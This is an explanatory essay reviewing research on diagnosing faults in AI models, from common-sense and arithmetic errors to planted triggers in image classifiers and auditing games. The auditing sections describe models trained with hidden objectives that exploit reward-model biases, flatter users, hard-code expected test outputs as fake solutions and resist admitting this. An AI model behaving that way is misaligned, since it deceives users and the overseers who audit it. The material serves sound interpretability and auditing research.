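"Missing common sense" may be the wrong name for some of these errors. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that hide an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting numbers. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap most often, 54.8% of the time, and MiniMax-M2.7 least often, 8.8% of the time. The researchers kept requests that had already made a model fail, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Neither this study nor Li and colleagues' tested the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models that now lead SimpleBench.

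Sometimes a model pointed out that a plan was impossible and then helped with it anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of cases. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked only about the underlying fact, the models answered more than 90% correctly. The researchers' conclusion that the knowledge is present but suppressed goes too far, because they tested only cases where the model had already noticed the problem. It is unclear how often the models knew the relevant fact when they missed the problem completely.

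The distinction matters for repair because more examples might supply a missing fact but may do little for a model that already has the fact and gives too much weight to the distance.

### Errors that disappear without a diagnosis

The error rate on SimpleBench fell from 58.3% for o1-preview to 13.4% for Fable 5.1. Developers probably removed these errors in bulk, through further training and longer reasoning, rather than by tracing them one at a time. This counts against the view that opacity prevents developers from fixing common-sense errors. For users who just want a better chatbot, general improvement seems to have done far more than diagnosis.

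It says less about whether developers can debug a particular error. Suppose a newly trained model recommends driving to the car wash. At least three different changes could have produced that answer, and they have different consequences for related questions:

| What training changed | Car wash | Tyre shop | Gift card from the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the answer to this question | Drive | Walk (wrong) | Walk |
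| The model leans more towards driving in general | Drive | Drive | Drive (wrong) |
| The model takes account of where the car has to be | Drive | Drive | Walk |

The first is plausible, since the question went viral and may well be in newer training data. The second resembles the case of GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who sees only that the old error is gone can't tell which related errors remain without testing for them. Retraining also doesn't help a company that has to fix the model it is already running. A new model can also bring new faults, as OpenAI found with its goblin problem.

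### Why did a model rank 9.11 above 9.8?

An arithmetic error looks like an easier target for internal analysis, because the right answer is certain and the prompt is short. In 2024 several chatbots gave 9.11 as the larger of 9.11 and 9.8. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, examined the error that year in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Its software listed groups of units that were active on the question, including some associated with Bible verses and with the attacks of September 11. The Bible association may help explain the error, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers switched off such units, the model answered correctly.

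Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the same model and reached a different explanation. The model got the comparison wrong every time in a question-and-answer format and right every time in a plainer one, so Sandoval compared the two runs. Some visible differences were misleading. The runs clearly diverged at layer 25 of 32, but copying that layer's activations from the correct run into the faulty one produced gibberish. At layer 10, formatting tokens received 75.6% of the attention in the faulty run and 59.4% in the correct one, but varying that share changed nothing.

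Copying only the output of layer 10's attention heads did correct the faulty run, and copying in the other direction made the correct run fail. Sandoval concludes that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads are enough, and that seven are too few.

The two-way result is good causal evidence about one prompt. The 1,000 successful trials add little, since Sandoval used a setting at which the model should give the same output each time. The paper is also inconsistent about how many heads a successful transplant needs. More seriously, the repair copies from a run that already has the right answer, and it didn't generalize. The model got only two of five pairs of numbers wrong in the question-and-answer format, and the transplant fixed one (9.8 against 9.11) but not the other (10.9 against 10.11).

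*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers another explanation. A model may receive 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", then compare the last tokens and judge 9.11 to be larger. Sandoval's other pairs provide a rough check. If Llama worked this way, it should also have ranked 8.12 above 8.7, 7.85 above 7.9 and 3.25 above 3.4, but it got all three right. The Bible-verse explanation has the same problem, because verse 8:12 comes after verse 8:7. An association with September 11 would explain why 9.11 is a special case, but not why the model also failed on 10.11.

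Each account may describe something that contributes to the error, but none predicts which comparisons the model will get wrong. A developer could have learnt more about that by testing a few hundred pairs of decimals.

### Reading "walk" before the answer

Jo also examined Qwen3-8B's activations as it worked on the car-wash question, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In 10 of the 16 runs where Qwen3-8B recommended walking, the oracle answered "walk" just before the recommendation. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time, which suggests that Qwen3-8B already favored walking before it gave its recommendation.

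But the oracle also answered "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in driving. The reading may reveal a default that longer reasoning occasionally overrides, as Jo suggests, but a developer couldn't have used it to predict which runs would go wrong. The oracle was also sensitive to wording. In a check on activations that already included the recommendation, it was right in 2 of 16 cases when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 11 of 16 when the question offered a choice between "walk" and "drive". These are small samples from one model and one question.

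### Tracing one answer step by step

Circuit tracing is the most detailed method for explaining single answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They first trained a more readable substitute for the model's blocks of units, built from 30 million features. Then, for each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They removed the minor features and grouped related ones by hand.

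In one test, researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating in parallel. Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers tested it on the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model answered with other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

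That explanation is much stronger than a picture of what individual features respond to, because it predicted the results of interventions. But it explains a correct answer to a question chosen for its clear steps. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases that still capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Someone debugging an error can't choose a convenient prompt. If errors were no harder to trace than those prompts, about three in four would still have no satisfying explanation.

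Some of the limits come from the method's design. The graph includes error nodes, which stand for whatever the substitute model fails to reproduce and have no interpretation. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph might show that the distance outweighed the need to have the car there, but not why the model attended more to one than the other.

Tracing was also slow, taking a few hours even for short prompts by Anthropic's estimate. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) later automated the grouping step by giving a language model descriptions of the features. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, their system found the intermediate step in 97. They also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a model pick out those worth a person's attention. Faster analysis would let a developer compare many failures, but better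 grouping can't recover anything the graph left out.

A further problem is that a group of units may not hold the relevant knowledge even if changing them changes the model's answer. In a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, removing 18 units made a model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran similar experiments on smaller models. In one, setting 12 chosen units to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. Replacing the chosen units' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended on the units, but they carried no detectable information about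 the particular city.

Yavuz's second experiment used two-step questions like the riddle. Across three models, copying 12 units' activations from the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12 units for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two combinations with no units in common could each change the answer. The combinations generally worked on rewordings of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions, so a combination found by tracing one wrong answer may not help much with the next.

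## Experiments with faults planted in image classifiers

Nobody knew why the model ranked 9.11 above 9.8, so the competing explanations were hard to judge. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the fault themselves. They train a model to rely on a spurious signal they have chosen, confirm that it does, and then test whether an explanation tool reveals the signal.

Image classifiers suit this design because a researcher can automatically paste a signal into thousands of photographs, and because most of the tools present their output as pictures. The networks in these experiments are small and old by today's standards, so the findings apply more to the tools and the people using them than to current models.

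### Horses, huskies and sharks

Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans seemed able to count because it responded to the questioner's facial expressions. It could not answer when it could not see a face. Researchers now use the horse's name for models that solve a task by relying on unintended cues, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two models trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were good at recognising horses. The researchers made heat maps by dividing each model's output score among the pixels. The map for one model, a deep network, marked the horse and rider, while the map for the other, an older type of classifier, marked the lower left corner, where some photographs had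 a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the collection came from Flickr, where horse pictures often had a copyright watermark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older model's "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". This is a diagnosis, in Zeller's sense, of a fault that nobody had planted. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* adds that a single test image can be enough to expose such a fault. That is true if the image has a tag, but about four in five of the horse photographs didn't.

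People can also miss what the maps contain. The same researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing a fault in the deep network. They found it only when software grouped similar maps together. The network was recognising some aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make each picture square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing how they padded the pictures strongly affected the output.

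The famous confusion between huskies and wolves was a planted fault. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learnt to detect snow. Their explanation tool, LIME, hides different patches of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The patches with the largest weights form the explanation.

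Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After they saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The improvement is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Snow is also easy to suspect, since nearly half the students had thought of it before seeing the explanations.

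A less famous experiment in the same paper used a naturally occurring fault. A classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism had learnt to use headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0% on its test posts but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere. A version trained without many of those cues scored 88.6% on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so the worse model had the higher test score. Crowd workers who saw explanations for both models side by side were good at picking the better one. Others marked words that the worse model should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. It did much better on the web pages after three rounds, which took each chain of workers under 11 minutes in total. This is good evidence that explanations can help with both diagnosis and repair when they highlight words, which people can judge one at a time.

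The third success came from a general view of a network, with no particular error to explain. Carter (2019) described activation atlases, large maps of pictures showing what combinations of units respond to. The atlas for "great white shark" had water and triangular fins, as expected, but also something that looked like a baseball. The network may have been confusing the ball's red stitching with a shark's open mouth. To test this, the researchers added a patch from a picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". In *Introducing activation atlases*, which announced the joint work with Google, OpenAI said it hoped that a better understanding of networks would help people identify weaknesses and investigate failures.

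*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* acknowledges that the atlas covers only activations that occur in the sampled images, in this case a million from the training data. It won't show a cue that appears only after the model's release. In both the horse and the shark cases, someone first had to notice an odd item in the picture. That raised only a suspicion, which a change to the input then confirmed.

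### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered whether people would notice a fault if they did not know what to look for. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, but the engineer does not know this.

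They recreated this situation with X-rays of knees, photographs of ten breeds of dog, and X-rays of hands, which models had to sort into five stages of bone development. In each task they added a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. People can easily see the tag and the stripes, but the blur is hard to notice.

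The researchers needed to confirm that a model really relied on the signal, so they defined a spurious score. Take images that lack the signal and that the model puts in some other class, then add the signal:

spurious score = share of these images that move into the linked class

Suppose the tag goes with the class "pre-puberty", and a model puts 1,000 untagged X-rays in other classes. If adding the tag moves 900 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Models in between, such as one scoring 0.5, belonged to neither group.

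They tested four feature attribution methods on these models by measuring how similar pairs of heat maps looked. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The comparisons correspond to three questions:

- **Known signal:** if the engineer looks at a tagged image, does the spurious model's map mark the tag? The researchers compared it with an ideal map that marks nothing else.
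- **Unknown signal:** if the engineer has only untagged images, does the spurious model's map look any different from a normal model's? High similarity means that nothing would alert the engineer.
- **False alarm:** does a normal model's map of a tagged image mark the tag anyway?

These are the results for the tag in X-rays of hands. The last column is separate because guided backpropagation, one of the four methods, behaved differently from the other three.

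| Comparison | Other three methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal: spurious model and ideal map | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal: spurious and normal models, untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: spurious and normal models, tagged images | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |
| False alarm: normal model and ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag when a model relied on it, but maps for normal models, which ignored the tag, also looked fairly similar to the ideal map. An engineer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the model uses it, and would have to add or remove the tag to find out, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses. For the blur, the maps failed even when the signal was known, with similarities to the ideal map of only 0.13 to 0.21.

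Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the tag who did not already know about it. The figures clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. With the other methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar, so comparing them would have shown a difference. But an engineer normally has one model and no sound copy to compare it with, and two sound models might also produce different maps.

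They also tested concept activation, in which the user collects example images of a concept and the method measures how sensitive a class is to it. When the researchers supplied the tag and the stripes as concepts, the method revealed reliance on them. It worked poorly for the blur, but it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they supplied only parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist, the results for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable, so the user has to think of testing for the tag. A program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments might make this unnecessary, but in a further test such a program isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

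Another kind of tool ranks training images by how much they influenced the model's handling of a test image. Given a tagged X-ray, it put more tagged training images near the top if the model was spurious. This worked for all the signals, including the blur, but someone again had to choose an image with the signal and notice the pattern. A common quality check for such rankings counts how many of the top images belong to the same class as the test image. That count was higher for spurious models, so the fault could make the model look better.

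### Would you recommend this model?

To see how people would interpret these tools, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate how likely they were to recommend each of a set of dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

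| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and concept scores conclusively rejected the spurious model.

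The explanations were still of some use. Without a warning, people rated the spurious model 4 if they saw only its predictions and 3 if they also saw an explanation. A careful tester might investigate a model rated 3, but a hurried company might release it anyway. People who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the spurious model lower than the normal one. The ranked training images seem to have produced only general doubt, since people who saw them gave the normal model a 3 as well.

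An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), helps explain the weak effect. They placed all the birds in the training photographs against sky and all the dogs against a bamboo forest. The network scored 97% on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had clearly learnt the backgrounds. The heat maps showed the network's reliance on backgrounds well.

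In the accompanying user study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. When a model relied on a spurious signal, most of them said the heat map did not highlight what they had expected. But they did not firmly reject the model. Their median ratings were 2 with two kinds of heat map and 3 with another, and some people still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, and mostly gave its predictions as the reason.

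Participants were probably right to trust the predictions more than the maps. For mislabelled training images, the maps looked much the same whether or not the model had learnt the wrong label. Some methods also produced nearly the same map after the researchers had replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers, although this should have changed the map drastically. But people can't detect a spurious signal from predictions alone if it happens to produce right answers on the images at hand. The participants were also judging dogs, which they could recognise. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may behave differently in tasks where they can't tell whether a prediction is right.

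### Searching for a hidden trigger

If no available image contains the signal, an engineer cannot make the right heat map. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this harder case in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 triggers in a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Each required altering a small number of training images, about one in 3,000 for most triggers. Some triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Others were textures, such as elephant skin, and the network always labeled a picture redrawn in that style "ice cream". The rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

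Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools on images that already contained a patch, which gave the tools an advantage. Most struggled to locate the patch better than an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes and uses no information about the network.

Casper and colleagues then tried nine methods that generate pictures of possible triggers from scratch. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best methods beat chance, but none enabled people to find the trigger more than half the time, and all failed with textures. Another 100 people saw all the methods' pictures together and did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Pictures of individual inner units strongly linked to the wrong answer were less helpful than pictures of the output.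 The researchers suggest that a trigger usually acts through a pattern across many units, and that looking at several units brings in irrelevant features.

A real investigator would not have a list of eight options, but the participants had no way to check their guesses. If a tool leads 40 people in 100 to the right trigger, an engineer could paste each suggested trigger into some photographs and soon find out which one works. A tool that is often wrong could therefore still be valuable as a source of guesses to test.

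The benchmark later became the basis of a competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the entries set a new record, but that helping people diagnose such triggers reliably remained difficult. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, had found similar limits when they tested whether visualisations of abnormal models differ from those of normal ones. The visualisations differed when a model's behaviour was starkly abnormal, but they were much less sensitive to subtle faults and often failed to identify the inputs that caused the trouble, such as images with a spurious cue.

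### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Several of these methods rely on feature visualisation, which starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make one unit's activation as high as possible. If the resulting image looks like feathers, an observer would naturally conclude that the unit detects feathers.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that step. The researchers showed that anyone able to alter a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while hardly changing how it handles photographs. Such tampering matters most to outside auditors, since developers have little reason to deceive themselves. The researchers therefore also tested an unaltered standard network.

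Geirhos and colleagues used units in the network's last layer, because each stands for one known class. If the visualisation for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and the similarity increased only in the last third.

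Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what such pictures can guarantee about a unit's activation. Suppose the activation ranges from 0 to 1, and a developer has the exact images that produce the lowest and highest values. Without looking at either image, the developer could guess 0.5 for a new photograph and be wrong by at most 0.5. For neural networks in general, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another unit could have the same extreme images and quite different activations for other images. The guarantee improves only with strong extra knowledge, for example that the activation is a straight-line function of a single input.

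This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the pictures usually mislead. A developer who treats one as a hint takes little risk. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a theory about it. The atlas researchers did roughly this when they followed up the baseball with a test.

Heat maps are also difficult to check. A common method is to delete the parts of an input that the map marks as important and measure how far the model's score falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a model that detects security flaws in code. Deleting the 20% of words ranked highest cut the score by about 72% for each of two attribution methods, while deleting a random 20% cut it by 88%. A large drop may therefore occur only because the damaged text no longer resembles the training data.

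He and colleagues propose planting a trigger gradually instead. A faithful map should mark the trigger more and more as the model comes to depend on it. In one example, the correlation between the two trends was 0.98 for a simple sensitivity map and 0.61 for LIME. They report that choosing methods by tests like this makes debugging much more successful, so some of the poor results elsewhere could be due to the choice of tool. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the methods they found to work well, integrated gradients, was among the four that Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2022.

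### How natural faults may differ

Planted faults could be easier to find than natural ones. The spurious models in the 2022 study had scores above 0.85, but a natural signal might affect a model only occasionally, or only in combination with other signals. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link, so real debugging may be much harder than their benchmark.

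On the other hand, natural signals may be easier to find than planted ones, because they come from how people collected the data, and someone who knows the data may guess them. A photographer might suspect watermarks on horse pictures, but knowing about frogs would not lead anyone to suspect a smiley face. Which effect is larger probably depends on the fault. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, and a difference between scanners may be about as hard to see as a background blur.

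Finding 5 of 12 planted triggers would not mean that a tool finds 5 in 12 natural faults either, because nobody chose the 12 as a fair sample of what goes wrong. The same is true of behaviours planted in chatbots. But when a tool is tested on natural faults, nobody can count the ones it misses. Lapuschkin and colleagues know about the aeroplane padding only because a second method found it.

Some faults don't involve a suspicious cue. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need used its inputs sensibly for that purpose. The loan classifier's fault was in its labels, and a heat map would have highlighted months in the job, which a lender can properly consider. An experiment that plants tags and triggers doesn't test whether a tool would help with either fault.

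### Models that people can read

If explanations of opaque models are unreliable, developers could build interpretable models instead, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). An explanation added afterwards is a separate, simpler account of the model, and it can be wrong about how the model works. When the model is a short list of rules, people can read the model itself.

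If the lender in the loan example had trained a short rule list on the same 100,000 records, one of the rules would very likely have been to refuse anyone with fewer than about 42 months in the job. An employee who knew the policy could have spotted the error by reading that rule. A rule list suits the lender's records because they have only 20 inputs, each with a plain meaning.

A single pixel has no meaning on its own, so a readable rule about photographs must refer to something larger. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that interpretable models can be less accurate or less flexible, and that a formula limited to five or ten inputs is unsuitable for text. One compromise is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts that people have named and bases its answer on them.

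Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced only a trained network's final layer, which adds up weighted features to score each class. They trained the new layer with a penalty on its weights, which pushed most of them to zero. In a network for recognising objects, this reduced the number of features used for each class from 2,048 to about 20–30, while accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

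They then tested whether people could predict the model's behavior. Participants saw pictures of five features for an unnamed class, along with the features' weights, and picked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

Wong and colleagues also used the method to find a fault that nobody had planted. An earlier classifier of abusive comments had treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of abuse, and other researchers had trained a new version to remove this bias. After giving the new version a sparse final layer, Wong and colleagues could see that it treated these words as evidence that a comment was harmless, instead of ignoring them. They confirmed this by adding "christianity" to abusive comments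 that the model had classified correctly, which changed its answer to harmless for 74.4% of them. With its ordinary final layer, the model misclassified 62.2% of the same altered comments, so the sparse layer had not caused the fault.

This is one of the clearest cases in which looking inside a model led to a diagnosis. As before, the features were groups of words, which people can read, and the researchers confirmed their suspicion by changing the input.

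Their results for image errors are promising but less complete. For over 30% of the misclassified photographs, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. People who saw a picture of that feature, without knowing either class, said it matched the photograph about 70% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature. So an engineer might learn, for example, that red tips led the model to mistake another object for maracas. But setting one feature to zero did not correct the remaining errors, and doing so for one photograph does not show how it would affect others whose classification depends on that feature. The features also still come from an opaque network. Wong and colleagues mainly presented visualisations from specially trained networks, because visualisations from standard networks are often hard to interpret.

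People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can read the whole model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with models that predicted house prices by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary, users found these models hard to debug even when they could see the weights. One possible reason is that someone may accept that a model adds a certain amount for each bathroom, yet not notice that it has overpriced a tiny flat with three bathrooms.

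## Experiments with behaviours planted in language models

A fault planted in a chatbot may be a habit or an aim that affects only some conversations, such as those with one kind of user. An investigator therefore has no obvious place to look, whereas a fault planted in an image classifier at least has to respond to something in a picture. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to behave in an undesirable way and others try to find the behaviour without knowing what it is.

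### Four teams and one hidden objective

For an auditing game in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, they first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it on conversations that exploited 47 of these biases. The model went on to exploit the other five too, which only the documents had described.

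Those five untrained behaviours help show whether an audit has found more than a symptom. An auditor who reported that the model adds chocolate to recipes would have found a symptom. One who reported that the model does whatever it has learnt that reward models score highly, whether or not users want it, could have predicted the five behaviours, and so would have come close to a diagnosis in Zeller's sense.

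Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three had its weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts through the API, the interface for outside developers. Those three teams found the objective, and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on audits of this kind.

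Two of the successful teams could use sparse autoencoders and soon found features related to the biases of reward models. The other successful team wasn't allowed to use these features and relied on prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. When the team began an answer like a private note about what the model "should remember not to mention", the continuation revealed the objective.

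Prefilling is a black-box method, so the game is weaker evidence for looking inside models than three successes and one failure suggest. The fourth team may have failed because it lacked the training data or had less freedom to shape the model's answers, rather than because it couldn't see activations. Teams also differ in skill, and four teams are too few to tell these explanations apart.

After the game, the researchers compared eight techniques, this time knowing which behaviour had been planted. Analysing the training data and examining features worked best, although a keyword search required knowing what to look for. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply was also promising. Marks said the model sometimes revealed the planted behaviour when writing as the user.

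### Replacing the teams with AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported giving the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent with tools for chatting, analysing data and examining features found the objective in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

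The interpretability tools did seem to matter in this game, where Anthropic found that both they and a search of the training data by meaning were key to winning. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so the result may not carry over to other models.

A different agent held hundreds of conversations with a model at once, looking for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by producing many transcripts that might show a problem, which a person then had to review.

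### Fifty-six models to audit

A game with one hidden objective can't show which tools are generally useful, because a tool may happen to suit that objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models covering 14 different behaviours, starting from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another, when it can't solve a programming problem, writes code that contains the expected test results and presents it as a full solution.

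There are four models for each behaviour. Two learnt it from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. All four seldom admit to the behaviour when asked, and in each pair, one is more resistant to admitting it than the other.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model in each setting, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

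With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three simple black-box tools made almost no difference, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%:

- prefilling the model's answer
- having it write the user's next message
- having it continue a piece of plain text outside the format of a chat

The same tools worked far better when a helper model generated a wide range of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Prefilling then reached 51.6%, writing user messages 53.2% and continuing text 58.0%, the best result of any tool.

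That 58.0% is an average of very different figures. Among models that had learnt their behaviour from documents, text continuation with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on the less resistant ones and 82.6% on the more resistant ones. Since all four groups are the same size, the method must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained with conversations. Asking a model to continue a document is a good way to recover something it learnt from documents. Developers don't normally train a model on thousands of descriptions of its own fault, so 31% may be the better guide to how well the method would find natural faults.

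### What the white-box tools added

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools. Two used steering, one to make the model answer more honestly and the other to make it more likely to admit its behaviour. The others were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (like the one Jo used on the car-wash question), and the logit lens, which converts activations partway through the network into scores for the next token. The table compares the average for all five with chat alone.

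| How the model learnt its behaviour | Resistance to admitting it | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lower | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Lower | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Documents | Higher | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Higher | Fell by 3.8 points |

The tools therefore helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit. Activation oracles and steering towards admissions were the most useful, but no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points for the models in the last row. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little in any group, and steering towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

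Sparse autoencoders did make a clear difference in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 when it also had a list of the features most active in the model, because it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government systems and asked about policy. It did better still with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles, 15 with prefilling and 15 with text continuation with a helper.

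No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write user messages, again with a helper, revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 for another. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies. The activations may have been uninformative because the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle all worked from the same 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned Anthropic, the relevant features might never have been active. Heat maps have the same limitation when no available image contains the spurious signal.

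### Why good evidence may not help an investigator

The researchers also assessed the tools without an agent. They applied each tool to each model and had a language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour, according to a post about the work by Sheshadri and colleagues. Tools that did well in this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

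Agents often neglected useful tools or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain text, the agent never did. When prefilling the model's response, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. A helper that tries many different inputs makes up for this. With one, text continuation reliably exposed certain document-trained behaviours, which the agent found in only about 15% of runs when it had to operate the tool itself.

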